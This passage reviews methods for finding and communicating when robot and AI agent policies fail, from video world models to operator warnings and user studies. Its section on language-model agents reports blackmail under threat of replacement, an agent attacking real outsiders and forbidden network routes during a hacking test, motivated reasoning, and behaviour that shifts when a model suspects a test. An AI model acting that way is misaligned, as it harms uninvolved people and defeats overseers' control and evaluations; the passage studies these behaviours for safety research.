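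The choice of training failures made a large difference. Xu and colleagues compared 140 spoiled demonstrations with 140 failures from ordinary runs of a policy. After training on the ordinary failures, the model's average value for successful sequences was 0.014 higher than for failing ones, compared with 0.124 after training on the spoiled demonstrations. A spoiled demonstration has the same starting scene and opening moves as a successful one, so it isolates the effect of the later actions, as an intervention on one factor would. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets also contained different types of failure. They did not test whether the repaired models rank policies better. The repair also requires running the bad actions somewhere, which world models were meant to make unnecessary.

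If a video model can already generate a failure but seldom does, searching for that failure may be enough. Many video models turn a block of random noise into a video, so different noise gives a different future for the same actions. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the noise until a vision-language model detects a chosen event in the video, such as coffee beans spilling. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise tends to produce impossible videos.

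This let the program detect 94% of possible failures, up from 54%. When a robot policy used the results to avoid risky actions, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. As with adaptive stress testing, finding a failure this way doesn't show how likely it is. The method also can't produce an outcome that the world model has never learned.

Shi and colleagues also used search to find the PushT starting conditions, described earlier, on which a world model predicts badly. Their program fits a statistical model to the errors found so far and uses it to pick starts from anywhere in the environment that are likely to have high error. It also tries changing one feature at a time in the worst starts it has found. On a set of 12,016 possible starts, 55% of these searches found a start above a chosen level of error within 64 attempts, compared with 41% of standard searches that used only the statistical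 model and 11% of random searches.

The advantage over the standard search could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and the standard or random searches did better in some simpler environments. Shi and colleagues don't propose a repair, but their list of bad starts shows which of the conditions learned from imagined rollouts to check first.

### Broad rankings and exact boundaries

The Veo results and WorldFailBench measure different things, although they seem to conflict. Choromanski and colleagues compared broad kinds of change, each averaged over five tasks, and the real differences between some of them were large. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of one scene that might differ by 4 centimetres. Errors in individual scenes partly cancel in an average but not in a single pair.

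WorldFailBench also penalises small errors in where a boundary lies. Suppose the real success rate falls from 100% to 0% when the cup moves from 20 to 24 centimetres, but a world model predicts the same fall between 24 and 28 centimetres. The model predicts 100% at both tested positions, so it gets no credit for the direction of the change and understates its size by 100 percentage points. It would still correctly rank a distant cup as harder than a near one. Since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where the real change was steep, small errors of this kind would produce many understated changes.

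The accuracy of the predictions may also depend on the type of change. Adding cloths and toys mainly changes what the policy sees, whereas moving, turning or resizing an object changes how the gripper touches it. Choromanski and colleagues report that their simulator has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In some of their videos, objects appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

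These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the seven models also did poorly on a broader comparison. When Zhang and colleagues used them to compare five policies on RoboTwin, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while repeated runs of RoboTwin had a correlation of 0.94. They averaged the correlations within each task, which is a harder test than comparing policies on pooled results. But the seven models may also be worse than Veo, which was not among them. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the seven further on expert recordings, which presumably contained few failures. Running Veo on the 60 boundary pairs would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

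For now, generated video is better suited to choosing what to test than to replacing the test. A few real trials can correct an overall bias like Veo's. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method called SureSim that combines many simulated rollouts with a small number of scenes run both in simulation and in reality. In its simplest form, the estimate is

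average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. In 50 scenes run both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds 42% of the time in simulation and 62% on the robot. Adding the difference of 20 percentage points to the original 40% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%.

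The saving is modest because the correction has its own uncertainty. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ across scenes, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the simple formula is less precise than the real trials alone. The bias may also differ between conditions, as it does near a failure boundary, so a correction measured in bright light may be wrong in dim light.

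Locating a boundary exactly still takes real rollouts, though perhaps not many. Suppose edited images suggest that object position is a policy's main weakness, and real trials show that the policy succeeds with a cup in its usual place but fails when the cup is 40 centimetres from there. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval locates the boundary to within 2.5 centimetres after four positions, or 40 rollouts at ten per position. This finds only one boundary, and the success rate could fall and recover more than once over that distance, so a few extra positions are worth testing.

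## Replaying test scenarios with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and by reinforcement learning. Its behaviour therefore comes only partly from a reward. The model is still a policy, because at each step it chooses the next action based on its instructions and the record of what has happened so far.

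The text in a language-model agent's context is nearly everything the agent observes, so an experimenter can intervene by rewriting a sentence. They can also stop a run at any point, copy the text, edit one copy and continue from both. The model's output is partly random, so each version needs many continuations, but these require only computing time.

The difficulty is choosing what to rewrite. Acharya and colleagues' grid game had 132 features, whereas any sentence in an agent's instructions, emails or files could be a condition. Nobody knows how often each scenario will come up in use, so a base rate over "all scenarios" has no clear meaning. Editing a sentence also rarely changes only one thing. For example, "The recipient is a real person" adds a fact, but it may also make the model more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

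### Threats and goal conflicts

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an early factorial experiment of this kind. A factorial experiment combines the settings of several factors. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Each model had a harmless business goal. The two factors were whether the model was threatened with replacement by a newer version and whether its goal conflicted with the company's new direction.

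With both factors present, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Either factor could also trigger harmful behaviour on its own, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), whereas the hypothetical robot failed only when the light was dim and the floor was wet. The researchers also deliberately left the models no easy, ethical way out in any of the conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much this contributed.

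In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign runs to these two groups, so the difference shows only a correlation and is weaker evidence than the comparison of threats and goals.

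In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges critics' objection that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it. As with searches for robot failures, the rate of the behaviour in a scenario found this way doesn't estimate its rate in use. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues therefore measured how much each of 12 environment factors changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, using regressions like those in the maze study. They also guarded against circular analysis, which counts the runs used to pick a scenario as evidence about it. Models at every capability level responded to instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently or to avoid misaligned actions. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts.

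### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who were not involved in the test. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

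Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten runs the instructions mistakenly put the network the agent needed off limits, and that the agent tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. A blocked route may make such behaviour more likely, as the lack of a harmless option may have done in the blackmail scenarios, but testing this would require a comparison with runs of the same task set up correctly.

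The records also left UK AISI's researchers still unsure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the most serious case. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that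 the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's commands, so the model's actions couldn't reach anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

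The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. It continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. But once the summary contained about four clarifications, it usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A mistaken belief about the maintainer, at least as measured by these answers, therefore doesn't explain the attacks.

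Adding a section that told the model not to attack had a much larger effect. With this section and the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%), so the replays could detect a condition that mattered. Three attacks are still worrying, but the rate might be different if the order were in the agent's instructions, where operators would normally put it, and not in a summary.

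These rates apply to an agent that has already planned an attack and is about to carry it out. The 21% from the original test covers whole runs, including those where the agent never reached that point. The same clarifications might have worked if given earlier in the task. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once begun.

The design also measures the effect of the number of clarifications better than the effect of any one of them. Each of the 16 clarifications can be present or absent, which gives 65,536 possible summaries, so the researchers sampled at random at each level. For a model whose attack rate fell, a regression on which clarifications were present could suggest which ones mattered, but Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall.

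Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

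Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it finish the task instead of following the evidence. They listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. One of the 15 was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

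Errors in one direction could have a simpler cause than a motive. Most people in a hacking exercise are simulated, and a model trained on many such exercises might come to expect this. But as the task went on, Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. A fixed expectation wouldn't explain the increase. The researchers had no access to information about the model's training, so they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

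### A hundred other scenarios

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They recorded how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
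|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Each model ran every scenario two to five times, and runs of the same scenario may have similar outcomes. The margin of error on Mythos 5's 60% would be about four points if its 500 runs were independent, and about ten points if the scenario alone decided the outcome, because there would then in effect be only 100 runs. The models at the top and bottom of the table differ by far more than ten points.

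Later Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, while the rate rose from one OpenAI model to the next. The 0% rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may have different causes. When Opus 5.5 didn't proceed, its reasoning mainly mentioned scope or harm, whereas the reasoning of GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mainly mentioned practical obstacles. These three models might attack more often in an environment where attacking is easier, which the researchers could test by removing the obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may also be low because 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they reached the turn limit.

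All 100 scenarios began after earlier attempts had failed, so they don't show how often the models would attack at the start of a task or how much the failures contributed to the attacks.

### Suspicion of a test as a condition

A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, or that someone is testing whether it behaves well. The first suspicion could make attacks more common, because a simulated attack harms nobody. The second could make them rarer. If T is the event that the model suspects a test of its behaviour, then

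P(attack) = P(T) · P(attack | T) + (1 − P(T)) · P(attack | not T)

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects it is in such a test, and attacks in 30% of the runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured attack rate will be 0.04 × 30% = 1.2%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, its attack rate in use will be 0.95 × 30% = 28.5%.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, but even a slight suspicion might change what a model does.

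The tester can't set this condition directly. They can make a scenario more realistic, but the model still infers from the remaining clues whether it is real. Telling the model that the situation is real may not help, since a test could contain the same sentence. The tester could in principle alter the model's internal signals, but strengthening a signal can have unexpected effects, as MIND's experiment with the π0.5 robot policy showed.

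The tester also cannot measure the condition reliably. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the simulated challenges. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it said alignment was at least part of the purpose in 45% of cases. Some of the difference may reflect unstated suspicion, and some may have arisen because the question itself suggested the idea.

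This makes it hard to explain why newer Claude models attacked less. They differ from Mythos 5 in their training, but they also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often, so the two possible causes are confounded, like dim light and pallets in the warehouse. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

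One way to separate them is to look only at runs in which a newer model shows no suspicion. If it shows suspicion in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 such runs remain, and even if none of them contained an attack, the true attack rate in such runs could be as high as 26%. Those runs may also be unusual, because they are not a random sample.

Simulation awareness may instead make a model attack more often than it would if it took the results of its commands to be real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the simulator had made up the results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

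They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Models can have the same suspicion in real use, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that attacks when it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

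This reply supports taking attacks seriously, but it doesn't show that a model is safe if it never attacks. If the model suspected a test in nearly every run, the tester has learned little about how likely it is to attack when it doesn't suspect one.

Comparisons between conditions are less affected by a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model suspects a test equally often with and without a goal conflict, suspicion alone can't explain a difference in its attack rate. The difference may still be smaller than in real use, because a model that never attacks when it suspects a test will show no effect in those runs. The tester also needs to measure the suspicion rate separately for each version of the scenario to check that the edit hasn't changed it.

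## Warnings to operators and studies with users

Knowing when a policy fails is useful only if it leads people to rely on the policy when it will do well and to step in when it won't. DARPA wanted its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to help operators decide how much autonomy to give a machine. With the programme's funding, the defence company BAE Systems built a system that predicts an agent's performance from the current conditions. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how the company tested it.

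The agent in this test was an image network, not a reinforcement learning policy. It estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, which had to steer around anything within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in a simulator, under conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

The system finds conditions with a topic model. Researchers mostly use topic models on text, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together and each document is a mixture of topics. Here the documents are images, and one topic might correspond to darkness. The model learns from the images, the network's performance and the network's strategy (a group of similar activation patterns inside the network), so that the topics reflect differences relevant to the network.

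Other models then use the topics to predict performance and strategy. A mismatch can serve as a warning. For example, if the network normally uses strategy 1 in the dark but is now using strategy 8, which has only occurred in sunshine, its estimate is probably unreliable.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the system identify the conditions that affect performance? | Above 95% |
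| Correctness | Does it predict the network's strategy? | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the network's performance? | 80% for short summaries, 99% with full detail |
| Reliability | Does the network meet the operator's requirements? | No score given |

Coverage earlier meant the share of failures that a condition accounts for, but here it has a different meaning. The high score is less impressive than it looks because the programmers chose the weather and the lighting, and it is a poor guide to conditions that nobody programmed, such as mud on the lens. Planer and Sierchio learned the conditions from the network's training images, and they don't say whether the scores come from new images.

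Their example of a reliability requirement is that the network must detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. They write that the system suggests an alternative when the network's chance of failing is above 99%. This may be a mistake, because an operator with that requirement would want a warning once that chance exceeded 1%.

### Short explanations and accurate ones

The two fidelity scores differ because a short summary has to combine situations with different outcomes. Planer and Sierchio don't explain how they turned Brier scores, where lower is better, into percentages where higher is better. If fidelity is one minus the Brier score, always forecasting a 50% chance would score 75%, and the 80% for short summaries is only slightly better.

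The warehouse example shows how detail can improve a warning's forecasts. "The robot fails in 60% of dim episodes" is short and true, and as a forecast for dim episodes it has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A longer warning adds that the robot fails in 80% of dim episodes with pallets and in none without them. Three-quarters of the dim episodes have pallets, so the longer warning's score is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.12, half the error of the shorter one.

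With many factors, the full version would need an entry for every combination. No operator would read them all, and many of the entries would be based on only a handful of episodes. One compromise is to compute each warning from all the conditions but show the operator only the one or two conditions that matter most at the time. Operators would still need a short version for planning ahead.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) tested whether more compact rules help people. Their program explains teams of reinforcement learning agents that each act on their own limited view. It runs the team many times, records the order of the tasks, and compresses the results into a rule, much as Hayes and Shah's method does. If the order of two tasks is unclear, the rule contains the word "may". For example, agents 2 and 4 can complete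 task C only after task A, and task B "may" also need to come before task C.

As a baseline, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and merged the answers. In a search-and-rescue game with nine agents and seven tasks, the baseline's explanations of when agents do something contained 54 conditions, while the new method's contained 11, two of them marked as uncertain.

Twenty-one people then answered questions about a smaller version of the game, using each kind of explanation in turn. They were much better at predicting when agents would do a task with the new explanations (d = 2.16, meaning the average improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of individual improvements). The effects were larger for questions about why agents did not do something (d = 2.96) and what agents would do next (d = 2.69). People took no longer to answer with the new explanations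 than with the others.

The baseline was weak because it came from a method designed for single agents, and its output differed from the new method's in more than length. The study measured how well users made predictions, but not whether they relied on the agents more sensibly. The new method's rules aren't always short. For a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, it produced 153 conditions, all uncertain.

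### Updating a warning during a task

A warning that was accurate at the start of a task can be out of date before the end. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* presents event-triggered self-assessment, which uses a surprise index to decide when a new forecast is needed. The index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred.

Suppose the robot's world model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of seeing one, 7% of seeing two and 3% of seeing three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 7% + 3% = 10%. If it sees two, the index is 3%. The robot reassesses the task when the index is below 5%, so it would reassess after seeing two craters but not after seeing one. To reassess, the program simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current state and computes a confidence score between 0 and 1.

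Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, explain that the score depends on both the share of simulated runs that meet a target and how far each run beats or misses it. Suppose the robot should arrive within 60 seconds, and half of the simulated runs are 10 seconds early while the other half are 30 seconds late. The chance of success is 50%, but the margins weighted by probability are 0.5 × 10 = 5 seconds early and 0.5 × 30 = 15 seconds late.

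Conlon and colleagues put the ratio of the two margins into the formula 1/(1 + e^−ratio). The printed formula cannot give a score below 0.5, because the ratio is never negative. Their robots produced scores near zero, so the program presumably uses the logarithm of the ratio. The score in this example would then be about 0.25, which an operator would be wrong to read as a 25% chance of success.

The 2023 paper tested the method on a simulated delivery task on a 50-by-50 grid with three possible destinations. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. The robot had one policy for each destination, trained by Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) on a grid without obstacles. The policies had therefore not learned to avoid craters, and the robot protected itself mainly by choosing the right destination.

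The researchers compared three ways of choosing: at random, by the confidence score before setting off, and by that score with reassessment along the way. They ran 100 attempts with each method on grids with fixed obstacles, and another 100 on grids where the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge. With fixed obstacles, both methods that used the score led to more deliveries than random choice, and reassessment made no difference. With moving obstacles, reassessment led to more deliveries than either alternative (p ≤ 0.0001). The paper's test statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 23% of the variance in deliveries in each environment.

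In a second test, the score fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. The rise matters too, because a robot will sit idle if nobody lifts an outdated warning.

The simulation favoured the method. The robot's world model behaved exactly like the real grid, except that it lacked the unknown obstacles. The trigger tracked the number of craters and dust zones in view, the two things that changed. A change that affected neither count would not have set it off. The researchers didn't try a simpler rule, such as reassessing whenever a new obstacle comes into view.

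The 2024 paper tested the method on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory, which followed planned waypoints rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Over 20 runs in each condition, the average surprise index was 0.91 when the world model included some sandbags on the route, 0.60 when it omitted them, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way. In the paper's simulations, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment took 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. That delay is too long for a car in traffic, though not for a robot that has stopped in front of a box.

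The researchers also ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. When a box blocked the route, the screen showed "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove the robot around the box. The supervisor then handed back control, and the robot reassessed the task. When the screen showed "very good confidence", the supervisor let the robot continue, and it reached its goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system's parts work together but not whether the system would help an ordinary operator.

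Both calculations belong to a framework called factorized machine self-confidence, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe. It divides an assessment into five questions:

- Has the program interpreted the user's intentions correctly?
- Does its model match the world?
- Is its policy, or the algorithm that computes it, good enough for the task?
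- Are the likely outcomes acceptable?
- How has it done on similar tasks before?

Israelsen and colleagues work out the third and fourth questions in detail, and the surprise index is one way to answer the second. Keeping the questions separate helps because the answers call for different remedies. In their example, a delivery truck has to avoid a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. The truck can get the lowest possible outcome score either because the roads make escape difficult or because the program ran out of time before finding a good policy. The dispatcher can't tell which from the score alone, but should cancel the delivery in the first case and allow more computing time in the second.

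### How people respond to warnings

Telling operators how well a robot will perform doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Most of the map was dark at first, and driving into a crater ended the task. The robot's policy came from a planning algorithm that knew the rules of the grid, not from reinforcement learning.

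Before some tasks, people received a message giving the robot's confidence on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either messages computed from 100 simulations or messages chosen at random. They also assigned each person either a robot that followed its policy or one that chose at random half the time. Everyone also did some tasks without messages.

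People failed less often with the computed messages than with none (p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their χ² of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives 0.15. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. People abandoned more tasks when they saw a message, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successes.

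The messages clearly affected who drove, with people taking more manual control when the message was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. People tended to follow the messages even when they were inaccurate, so an operator may act on a wrong warning as readily as on a correct one. The computed messages did not significantly increase trust in the robot, while good driving by the robot increased it by about one standard deviation.

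Participants still used automatic control for some of the tasks with poor ratings, and Conlon and colleagues suggest looking into a possible bias towards automation. The scoring may partly explain this choice. Each task started with 5 points, a failure lost all 5, and each manual move deducted 0.1. Driving 30 squares by hand would therefore leave 2 points, while automatic control would leave 5 if it succeeded and none if it failed. Automatic control has the higher expected score if its chance of failure is below 60%, assuming that the person never fails and doesn't switch partway. Whether someone should rely on a robot thus depends on the penalties for failure and intervention, as well as on how often the robot fails.

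A one-word rating also leaves out the reason for the warning. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested giving people more information. They recruited 112 people online and kept 101, who watched videos of real robot arms doing 16 household tasks. The robots' policies were trained by imitation learning. Before each video, people saw some combination of an estimated success rate for the task, a description of how the robot might fail, and the same two kinds of information for a similar task.

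Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been right slightly more often. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers inferred predictions from people's stated confidence and counted a neutral answer as predicting failure. But the estimates were the robots' true success rates, and a real robot's estimates would be less accurate.

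Most people still found the failure descriptions useful (63% for estimated failures and 71% for failures from similar tasks). When asked what else they would like to know, participants often mentioned the environment, such as how the robot had done in other settings. In a follow-up, 14 people in a university lobby watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf and gave similar answers. One worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor, and success rates don't measure the damage a failure could cause.

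People can also benefit from an imperfect agent without having to judge when it is reliable. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent narrowed the possible actions in a wildfire game and a person chose from what remained. In a study with 1,600 participants, people with this help did about 30% better than people alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. Studies of warnings would benefit from the same two comparisons. If a robot with a well-informed supervisor does no better than the robot alone, the warnings aren't worth the supervisor's time.

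### Showing people unfamiliar situations

People could also learn a policy's limits by watching it, but ordinary recordings mostly show familiar situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) therefore showed people what a policy does in places it seldom visits. A second policy first moves the agent to a new place, then the original policy takes over. This guarantees that the agent can reach the places shown.

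The user study tested the idea on reinforcement learning policies in a grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten videos and then answered ten questions about rooms where the agent might start once deployed. In the first task, participants saw the agent in a new room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

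| Videos | Chose the right video | Participants | Predicted success or failure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Moments when the policy strongly favoured one action | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Rollouts from unfamiliar places | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

Participants who watched the new videos scored significantly better on the first task but not on the second. Even on the first task, they scored 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The other two groups did far worse than guessing because the videos had misled them. The agent did well in the room where it had trained and usually failed in the new one, and one of the wrong answers showed it succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The new videos seem to have corrected this assumption without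 teaching people what the agent would do instead.

In this comparison, only the group with the new videos saw the agent in the room that the questions were about, so any video from that room might have helped as much. Singh and colleagues' study of pictures from a reverse world model has the same weakness, because only one group got a view of the original layout. Frost and colleagues also used a hand-written program to reach the new places, which would be much harder to write for a complicated environment.

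### When use differs from testing

These tests of warnings and explanations used simulations, games or recorded videos, except for the runs with the wheeled robot and the short study in the university lobby. None followed operators doing their ordinary work with a robot over weeks or months. In real use, the lighting, the tasks and the robot itself will differ from those in the tests, which can make a stated condition wrong.

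The mildest change is in how common the condition is. In the warehouse example, the robot fails in 60% of dim episodes and about 3% of bright ones. If the share of dim episodes doubles from 30% to 60%, the overall failure rate rises from 20% to about 37%. The statement about dim light is still true, but a plan based on the old overall rate now allows for too few failures.

A change in what accompanies the condition is harder to notice. The 60% figure depended on pallets blocking the aisle in three-quarters of the dim episodes:

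P(failure | dim) = 0.8 × P(pallets | dim)

In another warehouse, where pallets block the aisle in only a fifth of dim episodes, the failure rate in dim light is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. An operator who relied on the old warning would leave a useful robot idle. The statement "the robot fails in 80% of episodes with pallets" holds in both warehouses, because pallets, not dim light, cause the failures. Conditions that experimenters have confirmed by intervention are therefore more likely to still apply at a new site.

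Even a causal condition can stop holding if the policy, the robot or the environment's rules change. For example, worn wheels might make the robot fail even in a clear aisle. Frost and colleagues expect their videos to help little when the environment responds differently to the agent's actions everywhere, because the agent then follows a different trajectory from the same starting place. Israelsen and colleagues argue more broadly that every agent depends on its designers' assumptions, and that nobody can list and check them all in advance.

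In Conlon and colleagues' user study, for example, the simulations behind the computed messages used the policy as designed, apparently even for the robots that chose at random half the time. For those robots, a message of "good confidence" described a robot that drove better than the participant's.

Software updates create the same problem because they deliberately change the policy, while the conditions found earlier describe the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that people tend to assume updates are improvements. They may therefore relax just when they know least about the policy. The important conditions need new tests after every update, including those the update was not meant to affect.

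Warnings can also prevent people from noticing that a condition has changed. If operators never send the robot out in dim light, they will collect no new data in dim light and won't discover if the problem has gone. If they take over whenever a warning appears, they will record few failures whether or not the robot would have failed. Letting the robot continue despite the warning in a small, random share of cases where a failure would do little harm would keep the estimates up to date. These runs would also show where targeted data collection, of the kind that improved the grasping robots, is still worthwhile.
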